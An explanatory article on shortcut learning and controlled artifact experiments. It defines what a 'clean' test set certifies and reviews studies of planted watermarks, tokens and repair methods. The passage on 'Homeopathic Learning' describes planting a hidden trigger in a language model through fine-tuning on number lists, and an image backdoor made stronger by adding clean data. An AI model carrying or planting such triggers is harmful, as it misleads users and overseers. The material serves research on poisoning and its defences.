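# What "Clean" Means in Controlled Artifact Experiments, and What It Does Not Certify

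## Artifacts, shortcuts and experiments that plant one

In a controlled artifact experiment, researchers add a misleading cue to a machine-learning model's data and measure how much the model depends on it. The cue might be a watermark that appears mostly on pictures of one kind of object, or a stray date that appears mostly in favourable film reviews. Researchers run these experiments because a model can score very well for reasons that have little to do with its task, and they cannot detect this from the score alone.

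The vocabulary comes from supervised learning, in which a program, called the model, learns from cases with known answers. Each case, or *example*, pairs an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, with a *label*, the recorded answer, such as "horse". Examples that share a label form a class. The *training set* contains the examples used to adjust the model until its answers mostly match the labels. Researchers then measure the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that match the labels, on a *test set* of examples that played no part in training. This is called a "held-out test" because researchers usually hold the test set back from one large collection of examples.

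An *artifact* is a feature that correlates with the label because of how someone collected or built the data, not because of the task. A *shortcut* is a rule that predicts the label from an artifact, and it fails wherever the artifact no longer correlates with the label. An artifact is present in the data even if no model learns the shortcut. Several research communities study this problem under different names, including shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that each community mostly cites its own work.

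### The horse and the copyright tag

In the early 1900s Hans, a horse owned by the Berlin mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, appeared to add, read and keep track of the calendar, tapping out the answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst worked out how Hans did it. In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes alternating trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which no one present did, so that tiredness could not explain the difference. Shown a card with a numeral on it, Hans tapped the right number in 98 per cent of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8 per cent of 49 trials when the questioner did not. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 right, and 29 of 31 when the experimenters repeated the sums knowing the totals.

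So Hans was getting the answers from the people. To find out how, Pfungst fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans was right in 89 per cent of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6 per cent of the 35 in which he could not. He wore the blinders in all of these trials, so discomfort does not explain the gap. Questioners unknowingly jerked their heads slightly upward when the taps reached the right number, and Hans was responding to that movement.

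An earlier round with smaller blinders shows how partly removing a cue can mislead more than leaving it in place. Hans strained to look round the blinders, and in 39 of 108 trials Pfungst could not decide whether he had managed it. Von Osten counted these doubtful trials as ones in which the horse saw nothing. On that count, Hans was right in about 53 per cent of the trials in which his view was supposedly blocked, which would suggest that he did not need to see anybody.

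The best-known counterpart in machine learning also involves horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises small patches of a picture statistically. They did about equally well on horses, with an average precision of 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the older classifier (a score of 100 means that every horse picture is ranked above every other picture). Heatmaps of the pixels that contributed most to each decision highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier they highlighted the bottom left corner, where some of the pictures carried a copyright tag.

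When the researchers then cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the older classifier no longer labelled it "horse", while the network's label did not change. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the older classifier labelled it "horse". *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) traces the tags to the collection's origin in an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often bore a copyright mark; the benchmark's organisers and users had overlooked them for years. About 20 per cent of the horse images in the collection had such a tag, so it cannot account for the whole score. Hurdles and other show-jumping scenery also helped the classifier.

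### Why a held-out test does not expose a shortcut

A test on new pictures did not reveal this because they came from the same crawl and carried the same tags.

An invented example, the *corner-mark task*, shows how test accuracy can fail to reveal a shortcut. A model has to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs. The training set has 500 photographs of each animal, and a small grey square sits in the bottom right corner of 450 of the cat photographs and none of the dog photographs. The rule "square means cat, no square means dog" gets 450 cats and all 500 dogs right, which is 95 per cent, without using the animals at all. It also scores 95 per cent on a held-out test set of another 1,000 photographs with the same proportions. A model that recognises cats and dogs, ignores the square and errs on one photograph in twenty gets the same score.

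The two models are very different and the test gives them the same number. More test data from the same source would not help; it would pin down the 95 more precisely. What separates them is a change in the data. Without the squares, the shortcut answers "dog" a thousand times and falls to 50 per cent, and the other model stays at 95. (Real networks tend to mix the two kinds of evidence, so their scores land somewhere in between.)

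*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives a similar example with pictures of stars and moons. At least three rules solve both its training set and its held-out test: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by the object's location in the frame. People classify by shape, but a standard neural network trained on the pictures learned to use location. Before the final test, researchers choose between versions of a model by their scores on a validation set, another held-out portion of the data. Delzer and Bender point out that this portion often has the same misleading correlations, so a model that relies on them can score well at this stage too.

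One simple way to look for artifacts is a *partial-input baseline*, a model that researchers train and test on a part of each input that should not be enough to determine the answer. For a task that pairs a photograph with a question about it, they might leave out the photograph. If the model still does well above the rate of guessing, the wording of the questions must give away some of the answers, as in "What colour is the banana?" In the corner-mark task, researchers would crop every photograph to its bottom right corner, and a model that saw only those crops could reach 95 per cent accuracy where guessing gives 50. This would show that the corner predicts the label, but not whether a model given the whole photograph uses the corner. To find that out, researchers need to change the corner and see whether the model's answers change.

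### Planting an artifact

Lapuschkin and colleagues did this with a tag they had found. When researchers plant an artifact instead, they know which examples carry it and where, and they can raise or lower its frequency while keeping the rest of the data the same. They also choose which examples receive it, at random if they like, and keep the originals. A found artifact is correlated with other features of the data. Photographers who stamp their work may well also favour horse shows, for example, so tagged and untagged pictures could differ in more than the tag.

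Planting an artifact also avoids an argument about what counts as one, because nobody thinks a grey square is part of what makes an animal a cat. It is harder to say whether water is an artifact for the classifier that relied on copyright tags, which also recognised boats largely by the water beneath them. Boats float, but a boat in dry dock is still a boat. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) concede in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* that the line between a misleading feature and a harmless one often depends on what people expect of the model and on expert knowledge of the field.

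The procedure runs as follows.

1. Choose the artifact. It should be something the model can detect and something with no bearing on the task.
2. Fix how often it appears with each class in the training set. In the corner-mark task that is 90 per cent of cats and no dogs.
3. Train the model, preferably several copies from different random starting points, since one training run can differ from the next by luck.
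4. Build test sets with and without the artifact, from the same underlying examples, so that the artifact is the only thing that differs between them. Researchers call the set without it "clean", a word that here covers the planted artifact and nothing else.
5. Compare the scores. The difference between accuracy with the artifact and accuracy without it is the *artifact gap*; for the rule that goes by the grey square, the two scores lie 45 points apart.

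Step 2 doesn't change the labels, so every marked photograph labeled "cat" does show a cat. In a backdoor attack, by contrast, the attacker adds a trigger pattern to training examples from various classes and changes their labels to the one the attacker wants. The trigger is then the only feature that indicates the recorded label. An ordinary artifact nearly always appears alongside real evidence for the class, and Anders and colleagues argue that it therefore influences the model much less. Papers on both subjects use the word "poisoned" for the data, which can be confusing.

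Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026) give a recent example of the procedure in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*. They added a watermark to every training image of the digit 6 in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The watermark had three versions: a horizontal stripe in a fixed place, a dotted line whose position varied, and a small signature in the bottom right corner. They trained five copies of a small network on the resulting data. For the test, they kept the watermark but spread it evenly over all ten digits, so that it no longer predicted the label.

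They wanted to test a method for finding an artifact and removing it from the training data. Because they had planted the watermark themselves, they could supply an exact mask of its location and train a comparison model on the same digits without it. Networks retrained on the stripped images came within 0.7 percentage points of that comparison model in all three versions. No such comparison is possible for the copyright tags on the horse pictures, because nobody has the untagged originals.

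Delzer and Bender used a task closer to the corner-mark one, with photographs of smiling and non-smiling faces in which a watermark is associated with one of the two classes. Unlike Schnake and colleagues, they made sure that each class in their training data included examples with and without the misleading feature, because several of the correction methods they wanted to compare cannot run otherwise. They also used a program that searches for small changes to a picture that would flip the model's answer. In one case, when used to change "not smiling" to "smiling", the program left the mouth as it was and made the watermark more opaque. One picture is only weak evidence, but this result is what one would expect if the model had learned the shortcut.

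### A planted token in a language model

The same design works on text. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) planted artifacts in the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an existing language model to a particular task. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular method that saves resources by freezing the model's original weights and training only a small set of added ones. The "rank" sets how many weights are added. The tasks involved classifying texts, including film reviews, financial texts and short biographies, and the main experiments covered five models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters.

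The artifact was a token, the unit of text that a language model processes, roughly a word or a piece of one. The researchers inserted tokens only into training texts of one chosen class and varied four things:

| What they varied | Settings |
|---|---|
| Share of that class's texts with an insertion | 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent |
| Amount inserted per text | one token, or 5 or 10 per cent of the text's length |
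| Kind of token | dates, country names or HTML tags |
| Position | beginning, end or random |

They then scored each fine-tuned model on a test set without insertions and on a matching one with insertions made using the same settings as in training.

Their most striking result came from a harsher test, in which they added a date to all 25,000 test texts, whatever their class. A model fine-tuned on data that linked a single date token with class 0 assigned 24,686 of the texts to class 0. Another, fine-tuned with the date linked to class 1, assigned 24,488 to class 1. The base model split the same texts 14,003 to 10,997. This was the extreme setting, in which the date appeared in every training text of the chosen class and in no others. A model could therefore get every training example right from the date alone and had little to gain from reading the review.

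## What "clean" says about a test set

The artifact that "clean" refers to varies between papers, which rarely specify it. In *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023), a clean photograph of a skin lesion is one without the dark corners that a skin-examination lens sometimes leaves. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023), which also uses skin lesions, it is one without a coloured patch. A photograph with a coloured patch but no dark corners would be clean in the first paper and contaminated in the second.

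The statement "this test set is clean" is incomplete unless it specifies the artifact, called A from here on, and who or what decided which examples contain A. Linhardt and colleagues removed the pictures with coloured patches by hand. In another experiment, they used an automatic procedure to select photographs of mountain bikes without a grey frame. The choice of method matters because a tired person and a program miss different examples.

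### The definition

Cleanness is a relation between a test set, an artifact and a way of detecting the artifact. A test set is *clean of A*, under a given detector, if the detector's reading carries no information about the label. Write Y for the recorded label and let A stand for the reading, 1 if the detector finds the artifact in an example and 0 if it does not. The condition is

P(Y = y | A = a) = P(Y = y), for every label y and every reading a that occurs in the set.

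The left-hand side is the share of examples with reading a that have label y, and the right-hand side is the share of all examples that have label y. If the two are always equal, knowing the reading does not help predict the label. The ordinary held-out test in the corner-mark task fails this condition because half of its photographs show cats, but every photograph with a grey square shows a cat.

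Researchers who planted the artifact can use their own records to identify the pictures that contain it. If the artifact was already in the data, they have to build a detector or look through the pictures.

Papers on shortcuts use four constructions for their special test sets (absence, independence, reversal and filtering), under names such as clean, unbiased, hard and adversarial. Absence and independence satisfy the definition of clean, but reversal and filtering generally do not and are better described as stress tests.

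### Absence and independence

With *absence*, no example in the test set has the artifact, so P(A = 1) = 0. The counts below are for the corner-mark task with 1,000 test photographs.

| Absence | Square | No square |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0 | 500 |
| Dogs | 0 | 500 |

The detector gives the same reading for every photograph, so the reading cannot separate cats from dogs. The rule that relies on the square (the *square rule*) therefore falls to 50 per cent accuracy.

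Under *independence*, the artifact is present but equally common in every class: P(Y | A) = P(Y), with P(A = 1) above zero. The test set in the table below has 450 squares, as many as the ordinary held-out test set, but they appear with both animals.

| Independence | Square | No square |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 225 | 275 |
| Dogs | 225 | 275 |

Half of the marked photographs show cats, and so do half of all the photographs. The square rule correctly labels the 225 marked cats and the 275 unmarked dogs, so its accuracy is again 50 per cent.

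The two constructions can still give the same model very different scores. A *square-first model*, for example, answers "cat" whenever it sees a square and otherwise identifies the animal correctly. It scores 100 per cent under absence, but under independence it gets the 225 marked dogs wrong and scores 77.5 per cent. Both test sets are clean of the square. Removing the squares prevents the shortcut from causing errors, whereas spreading them evenly across the classes only prevents it from raising the score. A clean score means little unless the paper states which construction it used.

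Sometimes absence is not available. Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2020), in *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, built a version of the MNIST digits, called Biased MNIST, in which the artifact is the background colour. Every picture has some background colour, so nobody can make a test set without one. They chose ten colours, one per digit, and gave each training picture its own digit's colour with probability ρ and one of the other nine colours otherwise. For the test set they assigned colours independently of the digit, which corresponds to ρ = 0.1, and used the same number of pictures for every pairing of digit and colour. (Equal counts are a sensible precaution. If researchers tossed a weighted coin for each photograph in the corner-mark test, the share of cats among the marked ones would typically land a point or two away from 50 per cent.)

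An ordinary convolutional network, the standard kind for images, scored 100 per cent at every value of ρ tested when the test colours followed the training pattern. Its results on the independent colours were as follows.

| Training pictures with their digit's own colour | Accuracy on independent colours |
|---|---|
| 99.9 per cent | 10.4 per cent |
| 99.7 per cent | 33.4 per cent |
| 99.5 per cent | 72.1 per cent |
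| 99.0 per cent | 89.1 per cent |

A model that uses only colour scores 10 per cent, because one test picture in ten happens to have the matching colour. Bahng and colleagues deliberately limited a second network so that it could respond to colour but hardly to shape, and it scored exactly 10 per cent throughout. MNIST has 60,000 training pictures, so the difference between 10.4 and 89.1 per cent comes from raising the number of exceptions from about 60 to about 600.

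An artifact stops being independent of the label when it is even slightly more common in one class. *CENDRe* (2026), which presents a method for extracting concepts from neural networks, adds an extra shape to synthetic data with two classes. The shape carries no information about the label when it is split 50/50 between the classes, but with a 40/60 split, guessing the class in which it is more common would be right for 60 per cent of the examples that contain it.

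A test set with the mark on every example also satisfies the formula, because the mark then doesn't predict any class. Linhardt and colleagues tested each model twice, with the mark on none of the pictures and then on all of them. They call the second set poisoned, which is reasonable because the mark is present and can sway the model. On MNIST, where the training data had linked a small corner mark with the digit 8, marking every test digit reduced the original model's accuracy by about 30 per cent. When a paper compares the two sets, it is clearest to reserve "clean" for the unmarked one and call the other "artifact-bearing".

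### Reversal

In a *reversal*, the artifact appears with the wrong class. If c is the class the artifact accompanied in training, then P(Y = c | A = 1) < P(Y = c). The most severe version of the corner-mark test moves all 450 squares from the cats to the dogs.

| Reversal | Square | No square |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0 | 500 |
| Dogs | 450 | 50 |

The square rule now gets only the 50 unmarked dogs right and scores 5 per cent, and the square-first model falls to 55 per cent. This set is no cleaner than the original, because the square predicts the label just as well as before. Anyone who knew about the switch could answer "dog" for every square and score 95 per cent. A reversal is useful because it lowers the score of a model that relies on the shortcut, and a score far below guessing is hard to explain without that reliance.

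Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, tested both absence and reversal on chest X-rays. The task was to detect five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs. They gave each condition its own symbol and stamped the symbols onto training images as watermarks. Of the training images, 81 per cent carried the symbols of the conditions the patient had, 9 per cent carried the symbols of the conditions the patient did not have, and 10 per cent were unmarked.

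For testing, they used 234 X-rays from another collection, which three radiologists had labelled by consensus. They made three versions of this test set. The unmodified version has no symbols. In the "shortcut" version, each image has the symbols of the conditions it shows, and in the "adversarial" version, it has the symbols of the conditions it does not show. The scores below are AUCs for a convolutional network, averaged over the five conditions. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen image with the condition above a randomly chosen one without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

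| Test set | Trained on ordinary X-rays | Trained on watermarked X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.866 | 0.872 |
| Shortcut | 0.866 | 1.000 |
| Adversarial | 0.865 | 0.001 |

Only the unmodified set is clean of the symbols. The network trained with watermarks did marginally better on it than the one trained without them, so this score alone gives a reader no reason to suspect that network. In the other two sets, the symbol fully determines the label. An AUC of 0.001 means that the network separated the images almost perfectly but in the wrong order, because it followed the symbols.

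Palepu and Beam then trained the network further on a small sample of X-rays without any symbols. It still scored 0.992 on the shortcut set and 0.012 on the adversarial one. A model that had first learned to match watermarked X-rays with radiologists' written reports did better after the same further training, scoring 0.897 and 0.648. Palepu and Beam acknowledge that their symbols tracked the labels more closely than a typical watermark would.

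### Filtering

*Filtering* starts with an existing test set and a baseline b that predicts labels from the artifact alone. Researchers keep an example with input x and label y only if the baseline gets it wrong, meaning b(x) ≠ y. With the square rule as the baseline, filtering reduces the ordinary corner-mark test from 1,000 photographs to 50.

| Filtering | Square | No square |
|---|---|---|
| Cats kept | 0 of 450 | 50 of 50 |
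| Dogs kept | 0 of 0 | 0 of 500 |

These 50 cats have no squares, so the set satisfies the definition, but only because no dog had a square to begin with. If 50 of the dogs had squares, the filter would keep them along with the 50 unmarked cats, and a square would always mean "dog" in the filtered set. In any two-class task, the correct label is the opposite of the baseline's answer wherever the baseline is wrong. So if the kept examples include both of the baseline's answers, the artifact predicts their labels perfectly, in reverse.

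The best-known filtered set comes from SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference collection. Each example pairs a premise sentence with a hypothesis sentence. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it cannot be, and "neutral" otherwise. Crowd workers wrote the hypotheses and fell into habits, such as using negation in contradictions so often that it became a sign of that label across the collection. For example, the contradiction for a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks was that she is *not* taking money for any of her sticks.

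In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0 per cent of the test set correctly, compared with 34.3 per cent for always choosing the most common label. They called the examples it got right Easy and the others Hard. Three leading models of the time, which used both the premise and the hypothesis, scored 84.7 to 86.5 per cent on the full test set, 92.4 to 93.4 per cent on the Easy examples and 69.4 to 72.7 per cent on the Hard ones.

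The Hard set still contains artifacts, so the Hard score is not a measure of performance without them. By construction, the hypothesis-only classifier is wrong on every example in the set. Someone who saw only that classifier's answer could rule it out, choose between the two remaining labels and be right at least half the time, compared with about a third in the full set. Gururangan and colleagues make a related point about individual words. If researchers remove the contradictions that contain "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a new artifact. The drop of about 20 points is good evidence that the models relied on the wording of the hypotheses, though the examples kept may also be harder for other reasons.

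Which examples count as Hard also depends on the baseline. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), a word-counting classifier reached 64 per cent accuracy on SNLI from the hypothesis alone, and BERT, a pretrained language model, reached 72. The word-counting classifier would leave 36 per cent of the examples in the Hard set, and BERT would leave 28. *HypoNLI* (2020) uses the names Easy and Hard for a different split of the same test set. In that split, an example is Hard if all the telltale word patterns in its hypothesis point to a wrong label, which is a reversal, and the two subsets together hold only 2,087 examples. Accuracies reported on "SNLI Hard" in two papers may therefore come from different examples.

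Gururangan and colleagues suggested balancing artifacts across the labels as an alternative, which amounts to making the two independent. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) takes this approach, using a language model to write extra examples. In the original training data, 93 per cent of the hypotheses containing "no one" were contradictions. In the new test set, half are contradictions and half are entailments, and the paper concludes that the phrase has lost its predictive power. The imbalance is far smaller than it was, but by the formula the set is still not clean of the phrase. Contradictions make up only about 41.7 per cent of the new set, entailments another 41.7 and neutral examples 16.6, so 50 per cent is still above the base rate, and no example containing "no one" is neutral.

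### Other meanings of "clean"

Researchers also use the word for three properties that have nothing to do with a named artifact.

One sense of "clean" is correctly labelled. *INN* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2021) calls an example cleanly labelled if its recorded label y equals its true label y\*. The corner-mark training set is clean in this sense, even though it contains squares. A test set without squares can still have thirty cats labelled as dogs.

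In research on data poisoning, "clean" examples are those the attacker has left alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) reports cases in which adding clean examples made an attack work instead of diluting it. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The 5,000 lists they kept contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists, never answered questions in German. The researchers then mixed in 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written without the German instruction for users with other names or none. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72 per cent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the comparison prompts. Training on the 5,000 lists alone for as many steps still produced no German.

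A second experiment, with MNIST, shows the mechanism more clearly. The poisoned examples were 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The training data also included correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9. A small network trained on this data classified 9.8 per cent of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 unpatched, correctly labelled digits 0 to 4 raised the figure to 60.5 per cent. In the poisoned pictures the patch always appears with a digit from 0 to 4, so either could explain the label 7. The clean pictures rule out the digit, which leaves the patch. Adding 9,000 more 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered the figure from 9.8 to 6.2 per cent, so the effect depends on the contrast between patched and unpatched digits 0 to 4, not on the amount of data.

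These clean digits also show why "clean" needs to specify what the images are clean of. Clarke and colleagues put a white patch in the bottom *left* corner of half of them so that the network could not treat any white patch as a 7. Those images were clean of the trigger but visibly marked. Conversely, in some attacks the poisoned images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

For developers of language models, "clean" often means that the model did not see the test questions during training. This claim, too, depends on a detector. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes searching all the training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in a benchmark and removing the matching documents. The report states that this search misses paraphrased or translated questions. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) filters the test set instead,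 rescoring the models without any item that shares a run of 13 words with the training text. *Data Contamination in Neural Hieroglyphic Translation* (2026) offers a decontaminated test set of 34 samples whose translations never appear word for word in the training data, but warns that shared phrases may still help the model somewhat. A test set that the model has not seen can still be full of artifacts, as the one with the tagged PASCAL horses was.

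### Faint marks and blurred marks

Suppose the researchers' detector misses one in ten of the grey squares in the corner-mark task because they are too faint. The researchers run it over the held-out test set and erase every square it finds, which leaves 45 of the 450 squares, all on cats. The set is now clean of squares according to that detector. But for a model that can see the faint squares, a square still always indicates a cat, and the square rule scores 54.5 per cent instead of 50. The claim that the set is clean is correct as long as it names the detector. It supports a conclusion about the model only if the detector is at least as sensitive as the model.

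Human inspection may not be enough to show that a test set is clean. Blurring a face usually hides it from people, but in *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (2016) neural networks matched blurred faces to the right person, out of 40, more than half the time. Automatic detectors also miss faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) set out to blur every face in a collection of 1.4 million photographs, using a commercial face detector and then crowd workers to correct its output. They checked the result on 20 categories chosen because the detector was likely to struggle with them. The detector had missed an average of 2.15 faces per 50 photographs, and 0.95 remained after the human corrections. Volleyball pictures were the worst category, where the detector missed ten faces and the workers left five.

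*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) later found 142 units that responded selectively to human faces in networks trained on the blurred collection, compared with 213 in networks trained on the ordinary one. The faces that escaped blurring may partly explain the 142 units.

A blur that does hide the mark can itself reveal the label. If researchers blur all 450 squares and leave the other photographs alone, 450 cats have a smudged corner and no dog does. The set is now clean of squares, but the rule "smudge means cat" scores 95 per cent, just as the square rule did. Blurring faces has the same drawback, since Yang and colleagues found faces in 97.5 per cent of the pictures of bridegrooms and 0.1 per cent of the pictures of rock beauties, a kind of fish. Kline, Gaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Redaction to Restoration*, warn that covering patients' details in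 medical scans with black boxes or heavy blurring can introduce shortcuts for models that later use the scans.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, worked out how much an erasure can give away. Let C be the class, M the mask (the shape and position of the erased area) and x′ the edited picture. I(C; M) is the mutual information between C and M, which measures in bits how far knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

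I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left-hand side is how much the edited picture reveals about the class. The first term on the right is how much the picture reveals to someone who already knows the mask, and the second is how much the mask reveals alone. The last term is how much the mask could still add for someone who has seen the edited picture. If the erased area is plainly visible, the picture already shows the mask, so the last term is zero and nothing offsets the leak. In the corner-mark task, the label carries one bit of information, and a visible smudge on 450 of the 500 cats reveals 0.76 bits of it, as much as the squares did.

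The formula suggests two remedies. The first is to make the erasure hard to see. Rong and colleagues fill the gap with values estimated from the surrounding pixels plus some noise, and Kline and colleagues paint plausible tissue over the erased text. The second is to edit every example in the same way, so that the editing is unrelated to the class. Blurring the bottom right corner of all 1,000 photographs, including those of dogs, reduces I(C; M) to zero.

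Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, applied the second remedy to multiple-choice questions. The right answers came from real documents and a language model had written the wrong ones, so style might have revealed which answer was right. Xin put every option, right and wrong, through the same rewriting. In all ten of the computer code questions that Xin inspected, the wrong option differed from the right one by a single token, such as < in place of >. A general-purpose paraphraser might have corrected that token and left the question with two right answers, so for code Xin changed only variable names, formatting and comments.

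## What comparing clean and artifact-bearing tests shows

With a clean test set and an artifact-bearing one in hand, researchers subtract the second score from the first. The result, the artifact gap, usually serves as a measure of how much a model depends on A. That use of it rests on a short argument:

1. The two sets contain the same items, with the same labels.
2. Each item differs between the sets only in whether it has A.
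3. So if one model scores differently on the two sets, the difference is the effect of inserting A on this model and these items.

Linhardt and colleagues rely on this reasoning when they paste an artifact onto every test image and attribute any change in accuracy to it. Their conclusion covers only one trained model and one kind of artifact, and the kind matters a good deal. In experiments on MNIST digits, they made four artifacts equally common in training. A small corner mark and a missing lower half of the digit reduced the model's accuracy more than blur or a colour shift did.

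### A thousand photographs, tested twice

Suppose a model trained on the corner-mark task is tested on 1,000 unmarked photographs, 500 of cats and 500 of dogs, and classifies 900 correctly. Researchers then add the grey square to all 1,000, and the model classifies 600 correctly, so the artifact gap is 30 percentage points. Because both tests use the same photographs, the researchers can also compare the model's two answers for each one.

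| | Right with the square | Wrong with the square | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without the square | 580 | 320 | 900 |
| Wrong without the square | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 320 are dogs that the model now calls cats. The 20 are cats that it had mistaken for dogs, and it gets them right only because of the square. Both changes result from the shortcut, but the first lowers the score and the second raises it. The square changed 340 answers, while the gap is only the net loss of 300. The two totals alone show only that the square changed between 300 answers (no gains) and 500 (all 100 errors corrected and 400 new ones made).

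The accuracy gap between the clean and artifact-bearing tests can be zero even for a model that uses nothing but the artifact. Without squares, the square rule answers "dog" every time and scores 50 per cent. With a square on every photograph, it answers "cat" every time and scores 50 per cent again. Counting flips in both directions, or giving accuracy separately for cats and dogs, reveals that the model relies on the square.

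The gap also depends on which photographs get the mark. Linhardt and colleagues point out that marking every image is not the worst case, because it also marks the class that the artifact accompanied in training. In the example, marking only the dogs would leave 580 right answers instead of 600. If researchers mark a random fraction p of the photographs, the expected accuracy is (1 − p) × 90 + p × 60 per cent, or 75 per cent when they mark half.

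Matching the answers helps most when the gap is small. Take a model that drops from 900 right to 880, losing 30 answers and gaining 10. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance from one sample of photographs to another, is

√(30 + 10 − 20²/1,000) / 1,000,

or about 0.6 points. A gap of 2 points is more than three times that. If the two scores had come from two separate sets of 1,000 photographs, the standard error would be about 1.4 points, and the drop could easily be luck.

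### High clean accuracy does not clear a model of A

A second model might also get 900 of the unmarked photographs right, and still get 900 right with the squares on. The two models have the same score on the clean test because a model's response to A, however strong, can't affect its score if no item contains A.

Linhardt and colleagues added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion." to a quarter of the favourable film reviews in a training set. They then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The model scored 92.4 per cent on ordinary test reviews. With the sentence at the end of every test review, it scored 50 per cent, which is what it would get by calling every review favourable. A repaired version of the model scored 90.1 per cent without the sentence and 88.8 per cent with it. Anyone choosing between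 the two by clean accuracy would pick the original model, which is far less accurate when the sentence is present.

The purpose of their work was the repair. They imagined a user who receives a trained model from someone else and has only a small sample of data, in which the user finds no artifact. The obvious step is to train the model further on that clean sample. On photographs of skin lesions, where the artifact was a coloured patch, this was the only method they tried that raised clean accuracy. Accuracy with a patch on every photograph barely changed, so the gap between the two widened.

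The model probably still reacted to patches after retraining because none of the retraining photographs had one. The reaction therefore caused no errors that retraining could correct.

Their own method tries to weaken such habits without ever seeing the artifact. It multiplies the output a of each internal unit of the network by

c = E[a²] / (E[a²] + λ),

where E[a²] is the unit's average squared output on the clean sample and λ sets the strength of the correction. With λ = 1, a unit with an average squared output of 4 keeps 80 per cent of its signal, and a unit with an average of 0.01 keeps about 1 per cent. A unit that responds only to coloured patches is nearly silent on clean photographs, so the method all but switches it off. Single units often respond to several things at once, and a variant therefore applies the same scaling to combinations of units. On the skin lesions, this variant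 raised accuracy on the patched photographs by more than 10 points and kept clean accuracy where it was.

Retraining on clean data sometimes works. On MNIST, where the corner mark had lowered the original model's accuracy by about 30 per cent from its clean score, every repaired model, including the retrained one, stayed within 4 per cent of that clean score on both test sets. But retraining needed more than 200 clean images per digit to reach 90 per cent on the marked set, while the other methods needed 25. On photographs of mountain bikes with a grey frame, none of the methods improved the marked score. A user with only clean data could not have told these cases apart.

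### Five repairs compared

Delzer and Bender tested repair methods under harsher conditions. In one version of their smiling-faces task, every photograph has a watermark, which is bold on 98 per cent of the smiling faces and faint on 98 per cent of the others. The 800 training photographs include only eight of each exception (a smile with a faint watermark, or no smile with a bold one), and the 200 validation photographs include only two of each.

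The unrepaired model scored 94.0 per cent on the validation photographs but 51.3 per cent on the test set, which had 4,850 faces for each of the four combinations of expression and watermark. On its worst combination, it scored 7.3 per cent. The table gives the test results after each repair.

| Repair | What it does | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 51.3 | 7.3 |
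| Deep feature reweighting | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | 57.5 | 34.1 |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole model, giving more weight to groups with high error | 56.3 | 4.8 |
| P-ClArC | Removes the watermark's component from the network's internal activations | 65.9 | 27.6 |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains with a penalty for sensitivity to that component | 68.7 | 32.6 |
| CFKD | Adds generated pictures that flip the model's answer without changing the expression | 79.6 | 51.2 |

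Group DRO raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst group. Even the best repair left the model wrong on almost half of its worst group. CFKD had the highest average on six of the nine datasets, but on one set of tissue slides it left the average at 75.4 per cent and lowered accuracy on the worst group from 42.1 to 36.2 per cent. Its lead is also harder to interpret because Bender is one of the method's developers, and because the study used a model trained on balanced data in place of the human expert that CFKD calls for. The other four methods were given the correct group labels.

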